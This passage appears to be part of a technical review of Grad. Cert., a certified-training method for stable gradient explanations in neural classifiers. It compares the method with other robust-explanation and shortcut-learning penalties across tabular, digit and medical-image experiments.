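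Setting γ_t above zero makes the penalty apply to stable neurons too, because intervals on the weights widen the box even when no neuron can switch. This part of the penalty can reach zero only if the gradient is zero, because the allowed changes include multiplying all the last layer's weights by 1 + γ_t, which multiplies the gradient by the same factor.

### Zero penalty means local linearity

Suppose γ_t is zero and the penalty on a class score reaches zero at some x. The gradient box is then a single point. Because the box contains every gradient in the ball, the gradient is the same throughout, and

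f(x′) = f(x) + g(x)·(x′ − x)

for every x′ in the ball. In other words, the network is linear there. The converse doesn't hold, because a network can be linear and still have a positive penalty. The earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but near zero its interval is [0, 2].

Wicker and colleagues describe their penalty as enforcing local linearity. But if the explanation is the gradient of the loss, a zero penalty requires more than linearity, because the loss is itself curved. With squared error, the gradient of a ReLU network's loss is constant in the ball only if the output is constant there, which makes the gradient zero and the explanation blank. The same is true of cross-entropy, where the class probabilities would have to be constant. In practice, the ordinary loss keeps training well short of that point, because a network with constant outputs can't classify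 anything. Still, the penalty on a loss gradient favours flat functions as well as linear ones.

Wicker and colleagues illustrate the effect on the half-moons data, a standard toy problem where two classes of points form interlocking crescents in a plane. No straight line separates the classes, so an accurate classifier needs a curved boundary. The researchers trained one series of networks with increasing ε_t and another with increasing γ_t. In both series the boundary grew straighter, and at the largest setting the network became a linear classifier.

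The formula for one hidden layer suggests why this happens as ε_t grows. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function, and a larger ball reaches more creases. A neuron whose crease passes near many training points adds a large penalty to the loss, so its weights shrink unless the crease helps enough with classification. A neuron whose crease lies far from the data adds no penalty, but it is linear over the region containing the data. With a very large ball, the penalty is too great for the network to keep almost any creases within the data.

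The experiment also shows that extreme settings of α and ε_t reduce accuracy. The resulting linear classifier has perfectly stable explanations, but it misclassifies the points where the crescents interlock. Wicker and colleagues note that nobody would use such settings in practice because of the loss in performance.

### The penalty depends on scale

A width is measured in the units of the gradient, so it also shrinks when the whole gradient shrinks. Halving all the weights and biases of the last layer halves every class score, so no predicted class changes. But the gradient of each score also halves, and so does δ.

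In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.1, halving the outgoing weights shrinks the box from [1, 2] × [0, 1] to [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5]. The largest mean squared change falls from 1 to 0.25, so the network now qualifies for a certificate at τ = 0.3. But an attacker can still change the explanation from giving all the credit to x₁ to splitting it equally between the two features.

The ordinary loss counteracts this, because smaller scores mean less confident predictions, but the effect can be weak. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 4 points. The cross-entropy is then about 0.02, and halving the lead raises it to about 0.13, an increase of 0.11. If the widths add up to 2 and α is 0.5, halving them lowers the total loss by 0.5, which outweighs that increase, so training would still shrink the scores.

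For the gradient of the loss, the shortcut is often to make the scores larger rather than smaller. With two classes, this gradient is the gradient of the lead multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, so it shrinks as p approaches 1. For example, if a network has one feature and its lead rises steadily from 3 to 5 across the ball, with a slope of 1, the size of the loss gradient ranges from about 0.047 down to 0.007, a width of about 0.041. Doubling all the scores makes the lead run from 6 to 10 with a slope of 2, and the width falls to about 0.005, which makes the penalty about eight times smaller. However, the gradient now varies more relative to its own size. Its largest value is over 50 times its smallest, up from about 7 times before the doubling.

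Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, faced the same problem with curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Networks that resist attacks on their predictions tend to have small gradients, and networks with small gradients have small second derivatives even if they are no closer to linear. They therefore divided the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient plus a small constant, which avoids division by zero. They found that this ratio was similar on training and test data, while the undivided curvature was not.

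One can do the same with the gradient box and penalise

Σᵢ δᵢ / (‖g(x)‖₁ + c)

with a small constant c. Halving the last layer then changes almost nothing, because the numerator and the denominator both halve. In the one-feature example, doubling the scores raises this ratio from about 2.3 to 7.2 (ignoring c), so the normalised penalty would discourage the change that the plain penalty rewards.

The ratio is also closer to what people see, because software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the overall size of the gradient. If every gradient in the ball is nonzero and within D of g(x), then after each is divided by its own length, the change from g(x) is at most 2D/‖g(x)‖. This limit can be large even when D is small, if g(x) is also small.

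The drawback of normalising is that training can lower the ratio by making g(x) larger instead of making the box narrower. For example, adding 10x₁ to a class score leaves δ unchanged and, unless the score already falls steeply in x₁, increases the denominator. The explanation becomes more stable relative to its size, but a steeper score can make it easier for a small input change to flip the prediction. Srinivas and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that separates steepness from non-linearity. Wicker and colleagues normalise by the size of the gradient when they evaluate untargeted attacks on MNIST, but not in their training loss.

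Srinivas and colleagues give another reason to differentiate the loss instead of a class score. Adding the same function of x to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can completely change the gradient of each score. The gradient of a single score therefore need not reflect how the model classifies, and a penalty on it can fall without any change in the probabilities. The gradient of the difference between two scores does not have this weakness, although it still depends on scale.

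### Searching for the worst input

Before Grad. Cert., researchers trained for stable explanations by attacking the network during training. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proposed a loss they call IG-NORM:

L(x) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁, over all x′ in the ball.

Here IG(x, x′) is the integrated gradients attribution of the loss, with x as the reference input. It divides the change in the loss from x to x′ among the features. Each training step first holds the weights fixed and runs a gradient ascent attack to find an x′ that makes the second term large. It then holds that x′ fixed and updates the weights to lower the total. Both the attack and the weight update need second derivatives because they differentiate an expression that already contains gradients.

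The entries of IG(x, x′) add up to the change in the loss. Replacing the norm with this sum and setting λ to 1 gives max L(x′), the usual loss for training against attacks on predictions. Chen and colleagues call this a weak form of their own loss, because large attributions of opposite sign can cancel. If one feature contributes 5 and another −5, the sum is 0 but the norm is 10. For a one-layer classifier, the sum equals the norm, because the worst x′ shifts every feature in the direction that raises the loss, making all the contributions positive. Chen and colleagues also combine both aims in a loss called IG-SUM-NORM, which maximises L(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ over the ball. *FAR* (2020) covers these losses with a more general formula that leaves open the attribution method and the measure of dissimilarity.

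IG-NORM penalises steep gradients as well as changing ones. If the loss were linear in an ℓ∞ ball, its gradient would never change, but the second term would still equal λε‖g(x)‖₁. For their comparisons, Wicker and colleagues built a version that penalises change alone. They call it G-NORM, and it replaces the IG term with

α max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₁, over all x′ in the ball.

They search for the worst x′ with 10 steps of gradient ascent. Softplus has to replace ReLU, as in the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues.

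The maximum in G-NORM is at most the sum of the widths in Grad. Cert., because the widths cover any change from g(x). In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.1, both equal 2. A gradient search on the original ReLU network would still find a change of 0.

Training on such a search lowers the value that the search finds, which is at most the true maximum. The network can lower that value by becoming more stable or by becoming harder to search. Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, gradient search and interval bounds in a loss that covers only features known to be irrelevant. They warn that large networks tend to learn the patterns of the particular attack used in training. Training on an upper bound avoids this problem because the true maximum can't exceed the bound. However, the loss then also penalizes changes that can't happen, and the network may lose accuracy to avoid them.

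Chen and colleagues report that their search-based loss was hard to minimise too. On MNIST, the ordinary loss typically ended at about 1, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. They suspect that the second derivatives are numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architecture is unsuited to stable attributions. Training became very erratic as the networks got deeper. Grad. Cert. avoids second derivatives of the activation functions in ReLU networks, but it also has trouble with deep networks because its intervals get looser with depth.

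### Penalising gradients at random inputs

A simpler approach is to add noise to x and penalise the gradient there. Wicker and colleagues tested a version that adds the term α‖g(x′)‖₂² to the loss, where x′ is x plus a random draw from a normal distribution. They call it the L2 loss and trace it to Drucker and Le Cun (1992), who penalised the gradient at the training inputs themselves. Training uses many random draws, so the penalty controls the average squared gradient around x. But an attacker looks for the maximum, and a rare input with a very different gradient has little effect on the average. Ghitu and colleagues instead keep the worst of several random inputs, which comes closer to the maximum but still almost certainly falls short of it.

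In their main text, Wicker and colleagues say the L2 loss minimises a difference between gradients, but their formula contains only the size of one gradient. As Lee and colleagues point out, a stable gradient can be large or small. The linear function f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ has a constant gradient and Grad. Cert. gives it no penalty, but the L2 term is 13α at every input.

Penalising the size of the gradients helps with stability indirectly, because if no gradient entry in the ball is larger than M in absolute value, none can vary by more than 2M. This explains why Wicker and colleagues found that the L2 loss, like Grad. Cert., makes the half-moons classifier more linear. Penalising size also has the scale problem, because the gradients can shrink while their relative variation stays the same.

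### Certifying predictions leaves the gradient free

Gowal and colleagues' certified training also uses intervals, but only on the forward pass. It computes limits for the class scores and trains the network to classify correctly even when the correct class has its lowest possible score and the others have their highest. This limits how far the scores can move in the ball but does not directly limit their slopes.

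A score could rise by 0.1 as the input increases by 0.01, fall by 0.1 over the next 0.01, and keep alternating this way. It would always stay within 0.1 of its lowest value, so the prediction would never change if every other score stayed below that lowest value. But the gradient would alternate between 10 and −10, so an explanation based on it would reverse sign every 0.01.

Wicker and colleagues trained half-moons classifiers this way and found that even a strong penalty didn't make them linear, whereas Grad. Cert. did. In one of the classifiers, they point out a region where the input gradient could mislead a user about the classifier. On chest X-rays, training for certified predictions made the gradients considerably more stable, but they report that a gap of two orders of magnitude remained between it and Grad. Cert.

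Stable gradients don't guarantee stable predictions either. If the correct class leads by 100x for an input x, the gradient of the lead is 100 everywhere and δ is zero. At x = 0.001 the lead is only 0.1, and lowering x by 0.002 makes it negative. Preventing this requires limiting the size of the gradients as well as their variation. The gradient box can provide that limit, because the lead can't fall by more than ε times the sum of the largest absolute gradients in the box.

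## Robustness gained and accuracy lost in experiments

In 2022, Wicker and colleagues tested the Grad. Cert. loss on two datasets of financial records, one of handwritten digits and three of small medical images. Networks trained with it received certificates on all six. The drop in accuracy ranged from zero on the financial records to 20 percentage points on images of blood cells.

The experiments measure two kinds of robustness. Attack robustness is the share of test inputs on which a particular attack failed. Certified robustness is the share for which the gradient box proves that every attack within the ball fails. If an attack fails on 90 of 100 inputs and the box certifies 60, then between 60 and 90 of the inputs are truly robust.

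The attack on inputs is the gradient search of Dombrowski and colleagues. The attack on weights adapts the method of Heo and colleagues, which looks for one set of altered weights that corrupts the explanations of many inputs at once. The adapted version keeps every weight within its allowed range and searches separately for each image. Searching separately makes the attack easier, because the altered weights only have to work on one image.

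### Financial records

The Adult dataset is used to predict whether a person earns more than fifty thousand dollars a year, and German Credit is used to predict whether an applicant is a good credit risk. Wicker and colleagues study a user who tries to make the model appear to rely on a protected attribute. The target explanation has a 1 for each sensitive feature and a 0 for every other feature, but the attack counts as successful if it moves gender into the top five scores.

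On Adult, ordinary networks were vulnerable, and so were networks trained with the L2 loss, which penalizes gradients at noisy inputs. On German Credit, networks were harder to fool regardless of training method. Grad. Cert. had the highest attack robustness on both datasets and was the only method with any certified robustness. The experiments showed no drop in accuracy.

The absence of a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence here than it would be on balanced datasets. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than the threshold, and 700 of the 1,000 applicants in German Credit are good risks, so a network that gave everyone the same answer would score about 75% on Adult and 70% on German Credit. A penalty that removed much of what a network had learned might therefore lower accuracy by only a few points. The paper also doesn't list the radius for these two datasets, so it is unclear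 how large a change to a person's age or income the certificates cover.

This kind of certificate is available only when gender starts outside the top five. If a model actually relies on gender, the unaltered explanation already counts as a successful attack.

### Can the explanations reveal bias?

Wicker and colleagues used the same two datasets to study whether explanations reveal actual bias. They planted the bias by relabelling a random share p of each group, giving the majority the favourable label and the minority the unfavourable one. As p rises, group membership becomes a better predictor of the label, and a network will learn to use it.

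They then measured how much of the explanation belonged to the sensitive feature j:

|v_j| / Σᵢ |v_i|.

If gender has a score of 0.2 and the absolute values of all the scores add up to 1, gender's share of the total is 20%. The sensitive feature's share was much larger in the networks trained with Grad. Cert. than in the others. The paper suggests that local linearity gives better calibrated explanations.

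To check that the models had learned the planted bias, the researchers compared predictions for people who differed only in their sensitive features. The gap between these predictions grew with p on both datasets. Equalised opportunity, a statistical measure of how the model treats the two groups, also worsened with p on Adult but showed no clear trend on German Credit.

Unlike δ, the share doesn't change when the whole gradient is multiplied by a constant, so a network can't raise it just by shrinking its gradients. But a larger share could mean either that the network relies on gender as much as the others do and its explanation shows this more clearly, or that it relies on gender more. Greater reliance is plausible because a nearly linear model can easily learn a label that depends on group membership, while the penalty discourages the more complicated patterns that other features might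 require. To distinguish the two explanations, one could compare networks from different training methods whose predictions change equally when only gender changes. If the Grad. Cert. network still had the larger share, its explanations would be showing the reliance on gender more clearly.

The share also depends on the units of the features. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its gradient by 1,000 and reduces every other feature's share. Because the bias was planted through the sensitive feature itself, the study doesn't test models that discriminate through a stand-in such as occupation or address. In those models, the gradient for gender could be small. Wicker and colleagues say the method should supplement a thorough fairness evaluation, not replace it.

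### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, the attacker wants the explanation to highlight a usually blank corner of the 28 × 28 pixel image. Wicker and colleagues made 20 target explanations, each with a five-by-five square of ones near a corner and zeros elsewhere. An attack succeeds if the distance h between the new explanation and the target is at most τ = 0.04, a threshold they chose by looking at examples.

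Both the fully connected and the convolutional networks had strong certificates. For the fully connected networks, the certificates held even at ε = 1.0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a ball of that size contains every possible image. So no image could make those networks produce an explanation that counts as a match for one of the corner targets.

The importance of this result depends on how h was computed. The main text defines h as mean squared error, but an appendix describes it as the ℓ2 norm.

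Under mean squared error, an explanation made up entirely of zeros would count as a successful attack. It differs from the target only in the 25 pixels of the square, so its error is 25/784, or about 0.032, which is below 0.04. An error above 0.04 requires a Euclidean distance of more than √(0.04 × 784) = 5.6. The target has length 5, so no explanation shorter than 0.6 could be certified. The result at ε = 1.0 would then require the gradient of the loss to be longer than 0.6 at every possible image. That is hard to believe of an accurate classifier, because this gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the right answer.

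With the ℓ2 norm, a blank explanation lies at distance 5 from the target, far above the 0.04 threshold, so it counts as robust, as does every explanation with a norm below 4.96. A network with small gradients would therefore be certified for every image, no matter how much the pattern of its scores changed from one input to the next. This would explain the result at ε = 1.0. But an attacker would have to match the target almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the successful attack that Wicker and colleagues show against an ordinarily trained network.

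Neither definition fits all the reported results if the formula uses unscaled gradients. Perhaps the code rescales the gradients before comparing them, for example so that the largest score is 1. That would remove the problem with blank explanations, but the limits of the gradient box would have to be adjusted to match for the certificates to stay sound. The paper doesn't describe any rescaling, so settling the question requires checking the released code. Until then, the certified percentages on images are weak evidence that explanations remain stable.

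Whatever the scaling, a certificate against a targeted attack only rules out explanations that resemble the target. The highlighted pixels could move from one stroke of a digit to another without invalidating a certificate against corner squares.

A test against untargeted attacks should cover such changes. For this test, Wicker and colleagues divide by the length of the original gradient v, which deals with the scale problem, and set the threshold at 2.0, again by eye. In the main text they divide the length of the farthest explanation in the box by the length of v, but in a figure caption they divide δ instead. A threshold of 2.0 is too high for either quantity. Suppose the original gradient is (1, 0) and the box allows the first entry to fall to −0.9 and no higher than 1. The farthest explanation is (−0.9, 0), so the ratio in the main text is 0.9. The width δ is 1.9, so the ratio in the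 caption is 1.9. Both ratios are below 2.0 and pass the test, although the only important feature has changed sign.

A stricter threshold would fix this. If every explanation in the box is closer to v than v is to zero, they all point within 90 degrees of the original. Checking this would mean dividing the length of v′ − v by the length of v and setting the threshold at 1 or below.

The experiments also measured how often the networks' predictions were provably stable, using the bounds of Gowal and colleagues. Grad. Cert. also gave predictions considerable certified robustness, although the loss contains no term for it. This is probably because the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, which varies less when the outputs vary less.

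### Medical images

The medical images come from MedMNIST, a collection of small images for testing classifiers. PneumoniaMNIST has greyscale chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. DermaMNIST has colour images of skin conditions, and BloodMNIST has colour images of eight classes of stained blood cells. All are 28 × 28 pixels, like the digits.

In the tests, each pixel could change by up to 0.025 and each weight by up to 2.5%. On a 256-level brightness scale, 0.025 is about six levels, slightly less than the shift of 8 in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. Wicker and colleagues reused the corner targets from MNIST.

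On DermaMNIST, Grad. Cert. considerably raised every measure of robustness, for attacks on inputs and on weights. On BloodMNIST, the share of images with a certificate against input attacks rose from 0% to 73%. (The caption that gives this figure calls the image beside it DermaMNIST, but the accompanying 20% loss of accuracy matches what the text reports for BloodMNIST.)

The PneumoniaMNIST results show most clearly why attack robustness and certified robustness should be reported separately. An ordinary network already had high attack robustness on this dataset but no useful certificates. The network may have been robust, with intervals too loose to prove it, or the attack may have been too weak to reveal its fragility. Grad. Cert. gave non-trivial certified robustness, which removes this doubt for the images it certified, but it remains unknown whether the ordinary network's explanations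 were fragile.

### What the certificates cost

The table gives the accuracy costs that Wicker and colleagues report. They write them as percentages, which most likely means percentage points.

| Data | Values per input | α | Training radii | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | not listed | 1.0 | not listed | no drop |
| German Credit | not listed | 1.0 | not listed | no drop |
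| MNIST | 784 | 0.5 | several values of ε_t | 2 points lower for every 0.01 of ε_t |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 784 | 0.5 | ε_t = γ_t = 0.01 | 3 points lower |
| DermaMNIST | 2,352 | 0.5 | ε_t = γ_t = 0.01 | 5 points lower |
| BloodMNIST | 2,352 | 0.5 | ε_t = γ_t = 0.01 | 20 points lower |

The appendix describes the settings for medical images as giving good results "without dropping accuracy", which contradicts the drops of 3, 5 and 20 points that the paper reports elsewhere.

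Only the MNIST result shows how the loss of accuracy depends on the radius. At that rate, ε_t = 0.05 would lower accuracy by about 10 points. A user therefore has to decide before training how large a change matters, because accuracy falls steadily as the network is protected against larger changes.

Part of the variation between datasets comes from the number of input values. At the same average width, the summed penalty is three times as large for a colour image as for a greyscale one of the same resolution. The medical networks also had to keep their explanations stable when the weights changed, which may be why the X-ray networks lost slightly more accuracy than the digit networks at ε_t = 0.01, even though telling two classes apart seems easier than telling ten apart.

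None of this explains the difference between DermaMNIST and BloodMNIST, which share the same image size, network, α and radii. Class balance probably matters. About two thirds of DermaMNIST images show the same kind of mole, so a network that always gave that answer would be right about two thirds of the time, and accuracy can't fall much below that. No class dominates BloodMNIST in this way, so a network that can no longer tell similar cells apart loses far more accuracy. If this is right, the 5-point loss on DermaMNIST understates how much worse the network became, and a measure that weights all classes equally would show it better.

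Wicker and colleagues expect that further tuning could significantly improve the result on BloodMNIST. Lowering α for colour images or averaging the widths instead of adding them would be obvious first steps. Training could also begin with a tiny ball and enlarge it gradually, as Gowal and colleagues did for certified predictions, so that the network learns to classify before the penalty becomes large.

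Tuning for accuracy alone would be a mistake, because accuracy is usually highest with the penalty switched off. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem for certified predictions by using multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation, which searches for settings that do well on several measures at once. Applying this to Grad. Cert. would produce a curve of accuracy against certified robustness for each dataset. From a single result such as "20 points lower, 73% certified", we can't know whether accuracy would have fallen by 18 points or 5 at 60% certified.

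### Comparison with other training methods

The main experiments compare Grad. Cert. with ordinary training and, on the financial records, also with the L2 loss and Hessian training. Hessian training comes from *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and penalises curvature at the training inputs. In these experiments it also used softplus neurons instead of ReLU. Wicker and colleagues set its α to only 0.1 on the financial records because larger values sharply reduced performance. On the half-moons data, Hessian training made the boundary between the classes smooth but not straight.

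An appendix adds methods that search for the worst input during training. They include G-NORM and ordinary adversarial training, which trains on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the loss. The comparison uses an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a network for the chest X-rays.

For this comparison, Wicker and colleagues reduced the test radius to 0.0125 on MNIST and 0.02 on the X-rays, and left the weights fixed. The weaker methods would have shown too little robustness to tell them apart at the larger radii of the main experiments. All the methods had some attack robustness at the smaller radii. Grad. Cert. had by far the highest certified robustness, followed by the L2 loss.

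Whether only Grad. Cert. yields certificates depends on the radius. Training with the L2 loss also yields some when the ball is small enough, probably because smaller gradients tend to come with smaller weights, which keep the intervals narrow. The L2 loss is also simpler to implement and needs no interval arithmetic during training, so it is a useful baseline.

Certified robustness also favours Grad. Cert. because the test uses the same intervals that the training loss narrows. A network trained with G-NORM might be just as stable but have looser intervals. An exact solver could check this for a few inputs to a very small network. Wicker and colleagues mention such solvers, which need exponentially more computation than intervals, but don't use them.

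On 100 test images from PneumoniaMNIST, the average width of the gradient box was 10.199 after ordinary training and 0.026 after certified training for predictions, about 390 times smaller. Wicker and colleagues don't give the width for Grad. Cert., but it is two orders of magnitude smaller than the width for certified prediction training, which would put it somewhere near 0.0003.

The size of that gap makes sense given the loss. With 784 pixels and α = 0.5, an average width of 0.026 at the training radius would add 784 × 0.026 × 0.5, or about 10, to the loss. That would far outweigh the cross-entropy, which is only about 0.69 for a network that guesses between two classes, so training strongly favors smaller widths. An average width of 0.0003 adds only about 0.1.

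These widths are upper bounds, so the 10.199 for ordinary training may be mostly slack in the intervals. If Grad. Cert. made the gradients ten times smaller, that alone would account for one of the two orders of magnitude.

### Who has repeated the experiments

Wicker and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2023, a major peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. No other group appears to have published a replication of its results.

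Later work builds on the method without retesting it. Sosnin and colleagues extend the interval calculation to gradients with respect to the weights in their work on corrupted training data. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses the same extension to help protect the privacy of people in the training data. These applications suggest that the interval arithmetic is sound and useful, but neither measures whether explanations are stable. Ghitu and colleagues come closer to a retest because they train networks for stable explanations, but their aim is to stop the networks from relying on irrelevant features. The ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists Wicker as a co-author of all three papers.

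*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a different technique to certify the maps of 12 attribution methods against input changes of limited Euclidean length. Randomised smoothing draws many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the distribution of the results. Wicker and colleagues call such guarantees statistically sound rather than wholly sound, because they depend on random samples. Success with this technique doesn't confirm the accuracy losses or certified percentages of Grad. Cert.

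A replication would be most valuable on the image data. It could report the scaling of the gradients, test several thresholds and publish the size of the gradients alongside their variation. The networks are small, so this would take little computing power.

### Stable explanations without certificates

Two papers from 2026 report more stable explanations on larger networks, but they measure stability with attacks or random noise, which doesn't guarantee stability on untested inputs.

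Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, changed only the learning rate, the size of the training steps. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Training diverges if the steps are too large, but just below that size, SGD tends to settle where the loss changes gently as the weights change, because it would bounce out of a narrow valley. They argue that gentle curvature in the weights also means gentle curvature in the inputs, and prove this under several assumptions, including that training has nearly converged and that a certain signal-to-noise ratio in the layers doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

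The experiments used Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, and two standard image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Each image underwent a 10-step attack meant to change the direction of the gradient as much as possible while nearly preserving the class probabilities. The sensitivity score is roughly the distance between the gradients before and after the attack, each scaled to length one. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

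| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, moderate learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
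| Smoother neurons during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother neurons swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains on the worst nearby weights, much as adversarial training uses the worst nearby inputs. For the transformer, the high learning rate applies to everything except the final classification layer, which becomes unstable at that rate.

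For ResNet50, a fall from 0.61 to 0.10 means that the attack rotated the explanation by about 6 degrees instead of about 35. Accuracy rose by 6 points, and training took no longer. Penalizing gradient size gave slightly higher accuracy but made training about four times slower. This penalty resembles the L2 loss that Wicker and colleagues tested, so a penalty related to theirs can improve accuracy in some circumstances.

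The last row shows that stability by itself can be misleading. After the swap, ResNet50's explanations didn't change at all, but its accuracy was 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the other methods at the moderate learning rate, because several of them diverge at a higher one, and tuned only their method-specific settings. Some of the 6-point gain in accuracy may therefore come from a learning rate better suited to the task and have nothing to do with explanations.

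The attack is also fairly mild. It allows a total change of length 1 after the inputs have been standardised, which is about 0.003 standard deviations per value if spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. Mehrpanah and colleagues differentiate the log-probability, which gives the search a direction even in a ReLU network, but that direction comes only from the curvature of the output probabilities and doesn't account for neurons that are about to switch. A longer search with softplus neurons in place of ReLU might find larger changes.

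They also found that the benefit often does not extend to explanations based on attention weights, which record how strongly a transformer's parts draw on one another. In the standard design, these weights must add up to one, and a higher learning rate can make them more sensitive to attack. Removing that constraint restored the benefit in some designs.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a block that blurs the network's feature maps, the grids of activations that show where in the image each learned pattern occurs. The block applies a Gaussian blur, mixes the channels and adds the result back to the original map, so the network keeps its fine detail but sharp local jumps in activation have less influence.

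The experiments used two measures of stability. The first adds random noise to the image and compares the heatmaps before and after. By this measure, adversarial training improved stability on all three datasets, and the blur improved it further. The second, relative output stability, compares how much the explanation changes with how much the class scores change, and lower values are better. The table gives relative output stability for the plain input gradient.

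| Data and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

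Adversarial training made output stability worse on every dataset. The blur recovered a substantial part of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Ordinary networks still had the best output stability throughout.

Accuracy fell by about 10 points on the two sets of small images and by almost 30 on Imagenette, more than Grad. Cert. lost on any dataset, so giving up certificates does not guarantee a smaller loss. On Imagenette, the networks' predictions also gained little protection. After adversarial training with blur, only 13.5% of predictions were correct under attack, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The high learning rate used by Mehrpanah and colleagues did not reduce accuracy on the same ten classes, but their ordinary ResNet50 was much less accurate to begin with, at 77% compared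 with 96.3% for the ordinary network of Bhusal and colleagues.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate heatmaps for 20 images on a five-point scale, without telling them which network had produced each one. When asked whether the heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision, the students gave average ratings of 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. When asked whether it led them to trust the classification, they gave averages of 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The students thus placed more trust in the networks that were about 10 points less accurate, so a cleaner heatmap can raise people's confidence in a model even when its accuracy doesn't justify it.

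## Penalising the bound only on features known to be irrelevant

Grad. Cert. penalises every feature because it assumes no knowledge of which ones should matter, but sometimes people do know that a feature is irrelevant. For example, a hospital's tag in the corner of a chest X-ray has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, yet networks have learned to diagnose pneumonia from such tags. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

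*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. About half of its photographs of harmless lesions show a colourful patch. An ordinarily trained network correctly classified 96.5% of the harmless lesions with a patch, but only 55.9% of those without one.

One remedy is for a person or a program to supply a mask m for each training image, in which mᵢ is 1 if feature i is irrelevant and 0 if it is relevant. The loss then penalises the network for using the irrelevant features. Ghitu and colleagues combined such masks with the gradient box, so that the penalty covers a whole ball around each training input.

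### Why the gradient at one point is a poor signal

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the original mask penalty in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons", or R³ for short. In the form that Ghitu and colleagues give, the loss is

L(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ g(x)‖₂² + β‖θ‖₂²,

where θ contains all the network's weights. Multiplying by m removes the relevant features from the second term. The third term is weight decay, which keeps all the weights small.

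The second term measures the gradient only at the training inputs, and a network can satisfy it there while still using the shortcut. Suppose x₂ is the brightness of an irrelevant patch, which in the training data is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and

f(x) = x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₂ − 0.4) − 10·ReLU(x₂ − 0.6).

The score is x₁ when the patch is black and x₁ + 2 when it is white, so the patch has a large effect. But the whole increase happens between x₂ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, where there are no training images. The gradient with respect to x₂ is zero at both 0 and 1, so R³ gives no penalty.

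Heo and colleagues found this behaviour in a small network trained on points in a plane, where only the horizontal coordinate was relevant. With R³ and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point, as it should be, but it curved between those points. Strong weight decay straightened it. But weight decay smooths the network's response to every feature, so it also makes the relevant ones harder to use.

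### Protecting the prediction instead

As an alternative, Heo and colleagues proposed IBP-Ex, which applies the certified training of Gowal and colleagues to the masked features alone. It lets each masked feature vary within an interval, holds the others fixed and adds the resulting worst-case loss to the ordinary one. On the points in the plane, this gave nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

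IBP-Ex is less effective when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues tested it on a version of MNIST in which half of every image was a decoy that revealed the label during training but not in the test. Worst-group accuracy, here the accuracy on the digit the network classified worst, was 46.2% with the gradient penalty alone, 47.6% with IBP-Ex alone and 95.0% with both.

The gradient measurements suggest why the combination worked so well. With the gradient penalty alone, the median length of the gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of its length on the digit, because the penalty had shrunk the whole gradient. With IBP-Ex alone, the gradient on the decoy was about 5% as long as on the digit, but its median length was 6.7, so the network was still using the decoy.

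### The R⁴ objective

Ghitu and colleagues replace both penalties with one, which they call "robustly right for the right reasons", or R⁴:

L(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ g(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖₂, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε.

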